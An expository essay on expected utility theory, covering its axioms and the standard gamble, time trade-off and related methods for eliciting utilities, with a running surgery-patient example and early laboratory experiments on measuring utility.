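# Eliciting probabilities and utilities for expected utility: what the theory requires and what people can supply

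## The numbers that expected utility requires

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between options whose consequences are uncertain. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the basic idea in 1738, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches*, a report on decision psychology for the US Department of Defense, describes the rule as a series of steps. The decision maker first lists the feasible actions and all the possible consequences of each. Someone must then supply a number for how attractive each consequence is and another for how probable each action makes it. The decision maker multiplies the two numbers for each consequence, adds up the products for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total.

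An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out for the person deciding. A *lottery*, or gamble, is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability; a sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome. If a lottery L yields outcomes x₁ to xₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, and u(x) is the utility of x, then the expected utility of L is

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₖ·u(xₖ)

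Suppose a patient can have surgery or take a drug. Surgery gives her full health with probability 0.80, disability with probability 0.15 and death with probability 0.05. The drug leaves her in moderate pain for certain. Put death at 0 and full health at 1, and suppose that disability has a utility of 0.60 for her. Surgery is then worth

0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.89

and the drug is worth whatever moderate pain is worth. If u(pain) is above 0.89 she should take the drug, and if it is below 0.89 she should have the operation.

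The patient could probably rank the four outcomes easily: full health, then pain, then disability, then death. But a ranking isn't enough, because it fits a u(pain) of 0.95 as well as one of 0.70, and those two values lead to opposite recommendations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the problem with numbers. Even chances of utilities 2 and 4 average 3, which beats the 2.5 from even chances of 0 and 5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but the second pair now averages 5 and beats the first. So the patient needs utilities whose *spacing* is meaningful, and it isn't obvious what could make the spacing between disability and death meaningful.

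### What the axioms require of a person

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences between lotteries. They pictured a person who has "a clear intuition of preference" between any two events and can also compare combinations of events "with stated probabilities"; the essay *valence need not be bounded utility need not synthesize* quotes the passage at length. Four conditions on those preferences, the axioms, are enough to produce numerical utilities. The notation A ≼ B means that the person finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B means that she strictly prefers B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent. The lottery {pA, (1−p)B} gives A with probability p and otherwise B.

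*Completeness* requires that, for any lotteries A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The patient must be able to compare surgery with the drug, and also any other two lotteries over her four outcomes, including ones that no hospital offers. She may be indifferent between two lotteries, but she may not lack a view about how they compare. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this. How demanding completeness is depends on what "preference" means. Many economists treat a preference as just a disposition to choose, in which case she satisfies completeness automatically, since she will end up doing something. If a preference is a judgment about which option is better, she has to have made that judgment for every pair.

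*Transitivity* requires that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. The usual defence is the money pump. Someone who holds A, is willing to swap A for B and B for C, and yet strictly prefers A to C will make both swaps and then pay a little to get A back, leaving her with what she started with, less the payment.

Under *continuity*, if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p for which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. For the patient, some gamble between death and full health must be exactly as good as disability. No outcome can be so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. Many people resist this when the bad outcome is death and the gain is $10. According to the encyclopedia, though, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small chance of being killed.

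*Independence*: for any C and any p above zero, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. When two lotteries share a component, she must ignore it and compare only the parts that differ. People most famously break this axiom. In one example, a ticket is drawn from a hundred, and many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, many of the same people switch to the gamble. No assignment of utilities fits both choices. The French economist Maurice Allais introduced choices of this kind in the early 1950s.

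Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* spells out several requirements that the list leaves implicit. The person must understand the stated probabilities correctly, even awkward ones such as 16.67 percent, and must not distort them to suit her own disposition. She must get no satisfaction (or, presumably, dread) from gambling itself. She must also treat a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery it reduces to under the laws of probability.

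### Why there is exactly one number for each outcome

Continuity guarantees at least one probability at which a gamble between full health and death is as good as disability, and independence guarantees at most one. A gamble with a 0.70 chance of full health and one with a 0.60 chance, each with death as the alternative, share a 0.60 chance of health and a 0.30 chance of death. They differ only in the remaining 0.10, which goes to health in the first and death in the second, so someone who prefers health to death must strictly prefer the first. Any increase in the chance of health, however small, makes the gamble strictly better, so if she is indifferent between the gamble and disability at 0.60, she can't also be indifferent at 0.6001.

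Savage (1972) proves the general result in *The Foundations of Statistics*. For any option ranked between two gambles, there is "one and only one" mixture of the two that the person finds equally good. In his proof, she prefers the option when the probability of getting the better gamble is below a certain value, prefers the mixture when it is above that value, and prefers neither when it is exactly that value.

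Her utility for disability simply *is* this probability, once death sits at 0 and full health at 1. The question that looks for it, known as the standard gamble, is the usual way of measuring a utility. The definition also explains what the 0.89 meant. By independence, she can replace the disability in the surgery lottery with the gamble she finds equally good, 0.60 health and 0.40 death. Her chance of full health becomes 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.89, and her chance of death becomes 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.11. So choosing between surgery and the drug comes down to whether she would accept an 11 percent risk of death, with full health otherwise, to be rid of moderate pain. I

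f her answers obey the axioms, the same substitution works for any lottery over any finite list of outcomes, and this is the core of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The choice of 0 for death and 1 for full health was arbitrary. If death is −5 and full health is 5, disability becomes 1, and surgery and the dividing line for pain both become 3.9, but the decision stays the same. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, then so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Temperature scales can differ in the same two ways. Water freezes at 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit, and the degrees are different sizes.

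Ratios between differences in utility stay the same when the scale changes. It is therefore meaningful to claim that the step from death to disability is one and a half times the step from disability to full health (0.60 against 0.40), but not that full health is some number of times as good as disability. Comparisons between people also change with the scale. In the encyclopedia's example, two people have identical preferences over holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and both place Bangkok three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Cardiff might be a dream come true for one and merely the best of a bad lot for the other, but their choices between lotteries would never reveal this difference.

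### Counting the inputs

An option with k possible outcomes needs k − 1 probabilities, because they must sum to 1. A decision with n distinct outcomes needs n − 2 utilities, because the best and worst outcomes can serve as the fixed points of the scale. The patient's decision therefore needs four numbers. Its four outcomes require two utilities, for disability and pain, and surgery requires two probabilities, while the drug requires none.

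A choice among three treatments with five outcomes each already requires twelve probabilities and, if all fifteen outcomes are different, thirteen utilities. But those thirteen utilities determine the decision maker's preference between *any* two of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes.

All this assumes that someone has already drawn up the list of outcomes. "Disability" covers many conditions, and each one that the patient wants to treat separately adds another utility and another probability. Savage conceded that nobody could plan for every possibility, even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead reduce the problem to a "small world" that they can handle, and he could give no complete rules for deciding what to leave out.

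### Where the probabilities come from

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the probabilities are given as part of the lottery, as they are in roulette. Fishburn, in a survey of the field, describes the theory as bypassing personal probability altogether. In most decisions, the probabilities aren't given. The encyclopedia's example is a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how well they were collected and whether they apply to the day in question. Similarly, the patient's 0.80 may be the success rate in some series of past operations, and somebody has to decide how far that rate holds for her.

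The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that preferences could reveal probabilities as well as utilities, and the statistician Leonard Savage worked out a full theory in 1954. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), von Neumann and Morgenstern assume objective probability and derive utility, while Savage's axioms yield both probability and utility. In Savage's theory, people choose among *acts*, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the states' probabilities are not given. The expected utility formula is the same, except that each weight is now the person's own probability for a state.

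A person's probabilities can be inferred from her choices between bets. Suppose a surgeon can choose to receive a prize if an operation succeeds or the same prize if some other event happens. If she prefers the first bet, she thinks success is more probable than the other event. To turn such comparisons into a number, Savage assumes that the world can be divided into events as finely as anyone likes. Ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, have 1,024 equally likely results. If the surgeon would rather bet on the operation than on a set of 819 of those results, but would rather bet on a set of 820 than on the operation, her probability of success lies between 0.7998 and 0.8008. More tosses would narrow this range.

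Two of Savage's conditions are needed to infer her probabilities from her bets. The size of the prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on, and the prize must be worth the same to her whichever state occurs. The method would work poorly for the patient, because a prize she collects only if she dies is worth little to her, however likely she thinks she is to die.

Savage's theorem gives every event a single probability, to unlimited precision. His postulates implied that he could determine his probability that the next president would be a Democrat as exactly as he liked, but he admitted that he could do so "only roughly". He didn't think he could excuse this as a physicist excuses an approximate law, because his theory was "a code of consistency for the person applying it" and made no predictions about the world.

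Consistency also leaves many probability assignments open. Savage describes someone who thinks all 32 results of five coin tosses are equally likely, but also thinks four or more heads in five tosses is more probable than heads on the first two. These opinions are inconsistent, because equally likely results give the first event a probability of 6/32 and the second 8/32. The theory reveals the inconsistency, but there are infinitely many ways to remove it, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them.

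### Advice that rests on measurement

Economists often use expected utility *descriptively*, as an account of how people do choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it *normatively*, as an account of how people should choose. Using the normative account to advise someone is the *prescriptive* use. Savage allowed both descriptive and normative readings of his postulates. He thought them "crude and shallow" as psychology, though sometimes useful, and wanted them mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency".

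If the theory is meant to correct people, I think evidence that they break the axioms is no argument against the axioms as ideals. But this reasoning doesn't extend to the probabilities and utilities that the theory requires as inputs.

The theorems show that if a person's preferences are complete and consistent, utilities exist that represent them. On this reading, nobody has to calculate anything. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* presents subjective expected utility as a way of assessing decisions, under which rational people merely act *as if* they maximize it. A patient with complete and consistent preferences would already know whether she preferred surgery to the drug. A patient who needs advice doesn't know, so an adviser asks her simpler questions, turns her answers into utilities, and uses those to compute the preference she lacks.

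In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) regards an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision at hand to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be convincing in some cases and not in others.

The adviser's simpler questions are also choices between gambles, and reading a utility off the patient's answer assumes that she followed expected utility when she gave it. This is a descriptive claim about one person on one occasion, and it can be false. Moscati recounts a check that Savage and the economist Milton Friedman suggested in 1948. Suppose someone is indifferent between $600 for sure and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of $1,000 and a 0.4 chance of $500. If the utility of $500 is set at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1, the utility of $600 is 0.6. Suppose he is also indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 0.2 chance of $10,000 with $500 otherwise,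 so that the utility of $10,000 is 5. He should then be indifferent between $600 for sure and a 0.12 chance of $10,000 with $500 otherwise, because 0.12 × 5 is 0.6. If he isn't, at least one of his answers didn't measure what the formula needs.

An error of this kind could reverse the advice to the patient. Say she is indifferent between moderate pain and a gamble with a stated 0.95 chance of full health and a 0.05 chance of death, but she gives the small risk of death so much weight that she treats the 0.95 as if it were 0.88. The adviser records u(pain) as 0.95 and recommends the drug. Correcting for the distortion lowers her utility for pain to 0.88, just under the 0.89 expected utility of surgery.

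## How the standard gamble and related methods measure utility

The adviser in the surgery example needs utilities for disability and moderate pain. In a standard gamble for pain, full health and death serve as the *anchors*, at 1 and 0 as before. The interviewer varies the probability p of full health until the patient finds the gamble exactly as good as moderate pain for certain. If she follows expected utility, that probability is her utility:

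u(pain) = p

The description of each option has to include how long it lasts. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) offered a choice between ten years in the health state, followed by death, and a gamble with two possible outcomes, ten years of perfect health or a painless death within a week.

### Running the interview

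Middleton, Atkins and colleagues (2017), in *Societal preferences for adjuvant melanoma health states*, valued 14 health states connected with skin cancer treatment, and their *Standard Gamble Interview Script* gives enough detail to repeat the procedure. The respondent first ranks the health states from most to least favourable. The interviewer then shows a "chance board" with two choices. Choice A is to stay in the health state. Choice B is the gamble, drawn as a circle with a yellow part for perfect health and a blue part for death. The interviewer also states the odds as numbers of people. Out of every 100 patients who choose the treatment, 90 become perfectly healthy and 10 die, and nobody knows in advance which group they will be in.

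After a practice example about an operation on an injured leg, the interviewer offers a 100 percent chance of perfect health. Anyone who turns it down has probably misunderstood the task. The interviewer next offers a 100 percent chance of death, then alternates between high and low chances of perfect health (95, 5, 90, 10, 85, 15 and so on), moving toward 50 from both sides. Researchers call this a "ping-pong" search. When an answer shows that the respondent switches between accepting and refusing the gamble within a particular five-point interval, the interviewer goes through that interval one point at a time.

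The patient's interview about moderate pain might go like this:

| Chance of full health | Chance of death | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Gamble |
| 0% | 100% | Pain |
| 95% | 5% | Gamble |
| 5% | 95% | Pain |
| 90% | 10% | Pain |
| 91% | 9% | Pain |
| 92% | 8% | Cannot choose |

Her utility for pain is therefore 0.92, above the 0.89 for surgery, so the adviser recommends the drug. The same search would need 17 questions to find her utility of 0.60 for disability, because it reaches the middle of the scale last. The interviewer tells respondents that if they find the choice too difficult, they consider the two options equal. That is a substantial assumption, since someone who can't choose may not know which option she prefers.

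Other interviewers search differently. Jansen, Stiggelbout and colleagues, in *Patients' Utilities for Cancer Treatments* (1998), started at 50 percent and jumped to 90 or 10 depending on the answer. Stein, Dyer and colleagues, in *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* (2006), started with a low chance of full health and raised it in steps of five points up to 95 percent and one point after that. They chose this one-way search, called titration, because people had reportedly struggled to complete ping-pong searches. Their website also rejected illogical sequences, such as taking the gamble at one chance of full health and refusing it at a higher one.

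A third option is bisection, in which each question halves the remaining range. Seven questions are enough to search a hundred points, whatever the answers are. With titration, the number of questions depends on the answers, and *Time trade-off*, a review of methods, warns that respondents may notice this and choose their answers to finish sooner. The review also reports that titration yields values 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong, so the search procedure can change the measured value by more than the 0.03 that separates the patient's two options.

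Robinson and colleagues showed all the choices at once instead of in sequence, in a list of eleven rows running from a 100 percent chance of death to no chance. That suits an online survey, but steps of ten percentage points would place the utility of the patient's pain only somewhere between 0.90 and 1. Visual aids vary too. Stein and colleagues drew a bag of coloured balls, and the software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* blacked out a share of 100 faces.

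### Mild and temporary states

Death is an awkward anchor for a mild condition because many people would accept only a tiny risk of death to be rid of it, and a search in steps of one percentage point is too coarse to distinguish such risks. Death is also an awkward anchor for a temporary condition. To value a one-day seizure with the ordinary method, a respondent would have to weigh a single day against immediate death.

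The two-step or *chained* gamble replaces death with an intermediate state that is worse than the one of interest but better than death. For the patient's pain, disability can play this part. She now compares moderate pain with a gamble between full health (probability p) and disability (probability 1 − p). A second, ordinary gamble values disability against full health and death. Then

u(pain) = p + (1 − p) × u(disability)

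If she is indifferent at p = 0.80, her utility for pain is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92, the same as before. Measured as a loss from full health, pain is 20 percent as bad as disability, which is 40 percent as bad as death, so the loss from pain is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. Because of this multiplication, a change of 0.01 in p changes her utility for pain by only 0.004, which gives the adviser a finer measurement. But any error in the utility for disability carries over into the utility for pain. If disability should have been 0.50, pain drops to 0.90.

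The two-step version requires the patient to value a probability of disability consistently with a probability of death. She must also consider the intermediate state worse than the state being valued. Jansen and colleagues, who adapted the procedure from the health economist Torrance, asked women with early breast cancer to value six months of chemotherapy, using six months in hospital after a serious accident as the intermediate state. Four of the 70 women preferred the hospital stay to chemotherapy in the gamble questions, so the formula gave no value for them.

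Researchers also use chaining to keep death out of most questions. In *Analysis of SF-6D Health State Utility Scores*, respondents valued seven states on a scale from the best state in the questionnaire to the worst, known as "the pits". Only the eighth question mentioned death, and the researchers used the answer to convert the other seven values to the usual scale.

### States worse than death

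Some respondents would rather die than live in a particular state, so they take the gamble even when it makes death certain. The interviewer then turns the question round. Death becomes the sure option, and the gamble offers full health with probability p and the bad state h otherwise. At indifference, 0 = p + (1 − p) × u(h), so

u(h) = −p / (1 − p)

Someone who needs a 0.50 chance of full health before she will risk the state gives it a utility of −1. If she needs 0.75, the utility is −3, and if she needs 0.99, it is −99. A few answers like the last one would dominate a survey's average, so researchers often record −p instead, which keeps every value at or above −1, as in *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data*.

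The resulting number is no longer a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. If the person who needs a 0.75 chance is assigned a value of −0.75 for the bad state, an even gamble between full health and that state has an expected utility of 0.125. This is higher than the 0 assigned to death, so maximizing expected utility would mean taking a gamble that she has just refused.

### Certainty equivalence

In the certainty-equivalence method, the gamble stays fixed and the sure outcome varies. If c is the sure outcome that she finds as good as a gamble giving x with probability p and z otherwise, then

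u(c) = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(z)

The outcome must vary in small increments, as money and years of life do. Nobody can adjust "moderate pain" a little at a time until it matches a gamble, unless the adviser first defines many grades of pain.

The usual form uses bisection and needs no probability except one half. Suppose the adviser wants a person's utilities for outcomes from immediate death, at 0, to 40 more years of healthy life, at 1. The person finds 15 years for certain as good as an even gamble between the two, so 15 years has a utility of 0.50. She finds 6 years as good as an even gamble between death and 15 years, so 6 years has a utility of 0.25. She finds 25 years as good as an even gamble between 15 and 40 years, so 25 years has a utility of 0.75. With four more questions, the adviser could find the numbers of years with utilities of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

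The method also allows a check, using a gamble with a 0.75 chance of 40 years and a 0.25 chance of death. This gamble has a utility of 0.75 too, so she should find it exactly as good as 25 years. The calculation is valid only if she follows expected utility, treats a probability of one half as one half, and doesn't value the sure outcome more because it is sure. The standard gamble also requires the last condition.

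### Lottery equivalence

To remove the sure outcome, McCord and de Neufville proposed in 1986 that people compare two gambles. The patient could compare a 0.50 chance of moderate pain with a p chance of full health, where the alternative in both is death. The expected utilities are 0.50 × u(pain) and p, so at indifference

u(pain) = p / 0.50

A patient whose utility for pain is 0.92 would be indifferent at p = 0.46.

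Martínez-Pérez, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2024), in *A Spanish value set for the SF-6D based on the SF-12 v1*, used a different pair. One gamble gave full health with probability p and death otherwise. The other gave an even chance of full health or the state h. Setting p equal to 0.50 + 0.50 × u(h) yields

u(h) = 2p − 1

The patient's answer for pain would now be 0.96. An advantage of this version is that it treats states better and worse than death the same way. At p = 0.50 the only difference between the gambles is that one contains death and the other contains h, so her answer to the first question shows whether she prefers death or h. If she prefers death, p ends up below 0.50 and the utility is negative. The utility can't go below −1, however bad the state is, and any error in p is doubled in the utility.

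Lottery equivalence removes the effect of how she feels about certainty, but it still requires her to take the stated probabilities at face value, because p appears in the formula.

### Rating scales and time trade-offs

The quickest method involves no choices at all. de Boer, Stalmeier and colleagues (2002), in *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, gave patients a line 100 millimetres long, with "worst imaginable health" at one end and "perfect health" at the other, and asked them to mark where each health state belonged. To use such marks on a scale with death at 0, an adviser also needs a mark for death:

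v(pain) = (mark for pain − mark for death) / (100 − mark for death)

These ratings are utilities only if the distances a person marks on a line match the distances implied by her choices between gambles. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, point out that expected utility theory gives no reason to expect this. A consistent patient could mark pain at 75 and still refuse any risk of death above 8 percent. Her marks would rank the outcomes correctly, but the theory requires more than a ranking, as explained in the section on its requirements.

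Time trade-off does involve choices, but no risk. The patient chooses between t years in moderate pain and a shorter time x in full health, with death at the end of both. The interviewer varies x until she is indifferent, and

u(pain) = x / t

If a respondent finds ten years in pain as good as 9.2 healthy years, the utility of living with that pain is 0.92. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, the interviewers began at five healthy years out of ten, moved up or down in steps as small as three months, and showed the two lives on a "time board".

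The formula requires every healthy year to add the same amount of utility, but many people care less about more distant years. Someone who discounts the future at 5 percent a year values five healthy years at about 56 percent of ten. If she gives up half of a ten-year life to escape a condition, the condition's utility for her is therefore 0.56, but the formula gives 0.50. The same problem arises if she dislikes gambling with years of life, because each additional year then also adds less utility than the one before.

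For temporary conditions there is a chained version, in which the patient trades six months in the state for a shorter time in a worse one. For conditions worse than death, she chooses between dying immediately and living for a fixed period, such as ten years, with x years in full health and the rest in the bad state. The value is −x / (10 − x). Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead*, explain that the lowest possible value depends on the unit of time the researchers choose. It is −9 if people trade whole years, −39 if they trade quarters, and −119 if they trade months. The Canadian researchers replaced each negative value v with v / (1 − v), which turns −39 into −0.975. This correction is algebraically the same as recording −p in the standard gamble, and it has the same drawback.

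Tilling and colleagues also examined 369 studies that used time trade-off. About two thirds didn't report the wording of the question, and 90 percent assumed that every state was better than death.

### The trade-off method

All the gamble methods above use a probability to calculate utility, so if a person treats a stated 0.95 as 0.88, the error carries over into her measured utility. Wakker and Deneffe devised a method in which the probability cancels out.

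In their experiment on length of life, participants imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and having to choose between two operations. With the first disease, the common operation would give them 5 years to live and the new one 2. With the second, the common operation would give them 6 years and the new one some larger number. Each participant stated the number, x₁, that would make the operations equally good.

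Let p be the probability of the second disease. Indifference means that

p·u(x₁) + (1 − p)·u(2) = p·u(6) + (1 − p)·u(5)

Collecting the terms for each disease gives

p·[u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − p)·[u(5) − u(2)]

The left side is what she gains from the new operation if she has the second disease, and the right side is what she loses if she has the first. This equation alone reveals nothing useful, because p and both differences between utilities are unknown. So the researchers asked again, with x₁ in place of the 6 years and everything else unchanged. The participant stated a new number, x₂, for which

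p·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − p)·[u(5) − u(2)]

The right sides of the last two equations are identical, so the left sides must be equal. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by p leaves

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6)

The step from 6 years to x₁ is therefore worth the same as the step from x₁ to x₂. Repeating the question gives x₃, x₄ and so on, equally spaced in utility. On average, the 41 participants in the analysis answered 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years a utility of 1, the first three answers have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The first step took 5.3 years and the last took 8.4, so an extra year was worth less to the average participant when she already had many.

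The value of p didn't matter as long as it was above zero and stayed the same, and the participants didn't know it. The researchers told them only that about 66 percent of older people with their symptoms had the first disease, and that the figure for people their age was probably lower. An interviewer could even say just that the event will "probably" happen, if the respondent interprets the word the same way each time.

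The cancellation also works for someone who distorts probabilities. If she weights the second disease by w instead of p, w replaces p in both equations and also cancels. In some theories of choice, the weight also depends on whether an event brings the better or the worse outcome. The researchers allowed for this by keeping the 2 and 5 years below all the other numbers, so that the second disease always brought the better outcome.

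Participants using the tradeoff method have to keep four outcomes in mind, compared with three in a standard gamble, and Wakker and Deneffe found that people had more trouble understanding the questions at first. The method also takes one more answer than the standard gamble or certainty equivalence to obtain the same number of utilities, because the first answer can't be converted into a utility using a known probability.

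Errors also accumulate, since each answer becomes part of the next question. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the ninth value will typically be off by three times as much as the first. The bisection form of certainty equivalence has the same weakness, but its errors in one half of the scale don't spread to the other. An adviser can check for such errors by replacing the 2 and 5 years with another pair that produces the same x₁, which should leave the later answers unchanged.

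The interviewer also can't decide where the sequence will end. Four participants had to be excluded from the analysis because no lifespan was long enough to be their fourth answer. Like certainty equivalence, the method works best for quantities. It wouldn't directly measure the surgery patient's utility for pain, but it could measure her utility for healthy years, which would replace the doubtful assumption in a time trade-off.

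### Questions and minutes

To find utilities for three outcomes between the best and the worst, an adviser needs three points of indifference with the standard gamble, certainty equivalence, lottery equivalence or time trade-off, and four with the trade-off method. A rating scale requires three marks, plus one for death if death isn't an endpoint of the scale. A chained gamble adds one point of indifference for the intermediate state.

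Finding each point takes several choices, which multiplies these numbers. Three standard gambles take about 21 choices with bisection to the nearest percent. The ping-pong script can take up to 25 choices for a single state if the answer lies near the middle. The experiment in *Experience and rationality under risk* used the trade-off method with money and took 36 choices, seven for each of five steps plus one repeated question. Wakker and Deneffe avoided the search by having people write down the value at which their preference would switch.

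Published times are harder to compare, because researchers usually combine several tasks in one session. The interviews by de Boer and colleagues included a rating scale and the standard gamble for eight health states, a ranking, and a question about treatment. They lasted 58 minutes on average, and the longest took 140. Martínez-Pérez and colleagues took about 20 minutes to collect ratings and lottery equivalence answers for five states, along with some questionnaires. Wakker and Deneffe's sessions also took about 20 minutes, for seven to ten written answers. None of these figures includes much preparation, whereas Stein and colleagues gave their panel three hours of training before they valued states online.

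### Outcomes with several attributes

"Disability" and "moderate pain" are crude labels. A fuller description would specify how well the patient can move, how much pain she has, how she feels and whether she can work. The number of possible outcomes is the product of the number of levels for each attribute. The SF-6D, a standard way of describing health, has six attributes with four to six levels each, which makes 18,000 health states according to *Valuation of preference-based measures*. At seven choices per state, one person would have to make about 126,000 choices to value them all.

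Advisers avoid this by valuing the attributes separately and combining the results, which is legitimate only if the person's preferences have the right structure. One such condition is *utility independence*. It holds for pain if the patient's choices between gambles over levels of pain are the same whether she can walk or not, as long as her mobility is the same in both gambles. If it also holds for mobility, then on a scale from the worst combination to the best,

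u = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·u₁·u₂

Here u₁ is her utility for the level of pain and u₂ is her utility for the level of mobility, each running from 0 to 1. The weight k₁ is the utility of having no pain but the worst mobility, and k₂ is the utility of having the worst pain but the best mobility. A standard gamble can measure each weight. With more attributes, the condition must hold for every group of attributes and the formula has more product terms, but it still needs only one weight per attribute.

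A stronger condition, *additive independence*, removes the products. Consider two coin tosses. The first gives the patient either no pain and full mobility or severe pain and no mobility. The second gives her either no pain and no mobility or severe pain and full mobility. Both carry an even chance of severe pain and an even chance of immobility, so under additive independence she must be indifferent between them. A patient who could bear either problem but not both together would choose the second, and a sum of separate utilities for pain and mobility would misrepresent her preferences.

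For the SF-6D, these conditions greatly reduce the number of gambles needed. The levels between the best and worst of each attribute require 19. Under utility independence, the weights require six more, for a total of 25. Under additive independence, they require only five, for a total of 24, because the six weights must sum to 1. In either case, one further gamble places the worst state relative to death. *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* describes an application of this approach in which patients valued both states that varied a single attribute and "corner" states, with each attribute at either its best or its worst level.

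Martínez-Pérez and colleagues divided the valuations among about a thousand people. An additive model requires values for at least 49 of the 18,000 states, and each person valued no more than five. The researchers then estimated how much each level of each attribute lowers utility from that of full health. For one fairly severe state in a shorter version of the SF-6D, the six deductions add up to 0.817, leaving a utility of 0.183. The researchers found no significant interactions between attributes, which favours the additive model as a description of the average. But no respondent answered enough questions to determine their own utilities, so an adviser who used these figures for the surgery patient would be substituting other people's preferences for the patient's own.

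## Laboratory experiments on methods that should agree

If the surgery patient maximizes expected utility, she has one utility for moderate pain, and every valid method has to return it. If a standard gamble gives 0.92 and a lottery equivalence question gives 0.75, at least one of them is wrong. Experimenters can therefore test the methods without knowing anyone's true utilities, by asking the same people about the same outcomes in different ways and comparing the results. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two methods with the same bias would also agree.

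### Small bets for real money

Moscati describes a 1949 experiment in which the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee tried to measure utility with real bets. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard received a dollar at the start of each session and chose whether to bet on rolls of five dice. A losing bet cost 5 cents, and a winning one paid from 2.5 cents to $5.07.

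Suppose that refusing the bet has a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents has a utility of −1. A player who is indifferent about a bet that pays M with probability p then has

u(M) = (1 − p) / p

At a one-in-six chance of winning, for example, the prize that makes a player indifferent has a utility of 5. Mosteller and Nogee looked for this prize at seven odds, which gave them seven points on each player's utility curve. They obtained curves for everyone except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk, while the guardsmen tended to seek it.

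The researchers then used the curves to predict choices in more complicated bets, with two dice hands to beat and two possible prizes. They described the predictions as "not so good as might be hoped", though right in their general direction.

The calculation assumed that players took the stated odds at face value. Ward Edwards, another of Mosteller's students, soon found evidence that bettors don't. If they don't, the formula contains two unknowns, because a player who accepts a one-in-six bet may value the prize highly or may treat his chance as better than one in six.

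Two philosophers at Stanford, Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, and the psychologist Sidney Siegel found a way around this in 1954. They needed an event that people would treat as exactly as likely as its opposite. A coin didn't work, because in trial runs many students would rather win on heads than on tails. So the researchers made a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Students didn't care which syllable won, so the two events had the same probability for them, and that probability cancels. If a student is indifferent between a gamble on prizes a and b and a gamble on prizes c and d, then

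u(a) + u(b) = u(c) + u(d)

Almost all the choices were between two gambles, so any pleasure or discomfort in gambling itself should have affected both options equally. The researchers could place upper and lower bounds on the utility curves of 15 of their 19 students. They remeasured ten of the 15 a few days to several weeks later, and nine produced curves similar to their first.

Both teams concluded that utility could be measured. The Stanford result is cleaner, but it shows only that one method gives repeatable results when the event is fifty-fifty and the stakes run from a loss of 35 cents to a gain of 50 cents. The approach did worse with prizes other than money. When Davidson and Suppes offered classical records to seven music students, so many choices were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) that it was hard to establish even a ranking.

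### One gamble, two questions

Suppose someone answers a certainty equivalence question by saying that $4,000 for sure is exactly as good as an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. If an interviewer later uses a standard gamble and asks her what chance of $10,000 is as good as $4,000 for sure, she has to answer 50 percent to be consistent.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran four experiments of this kind, using both gains and losses and asking the two questions in either order. They found serious inconsistencies in all four. The standard gamble generally gives higher utilities. The person in the example, for instance, might now want a 60 percent chance before giving up her $4,000.

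Distorted probabilities can't explain this result. If an even chance feels like 42 percent to her, it should feel that way in both questions, and her answers should still match. Hershey and Schoemaker also considered random error, which can bias the results, but not in the pattern they saw. Their preferred explanation is that people compare the outcomes with something different in each question. In the certainty equivalence question, $10,000 and $4,000 both look like gains. In the standard gamble, the sure $4,000 feels like money she already has, so she sees a possible loss in the gamble and demands better odds.

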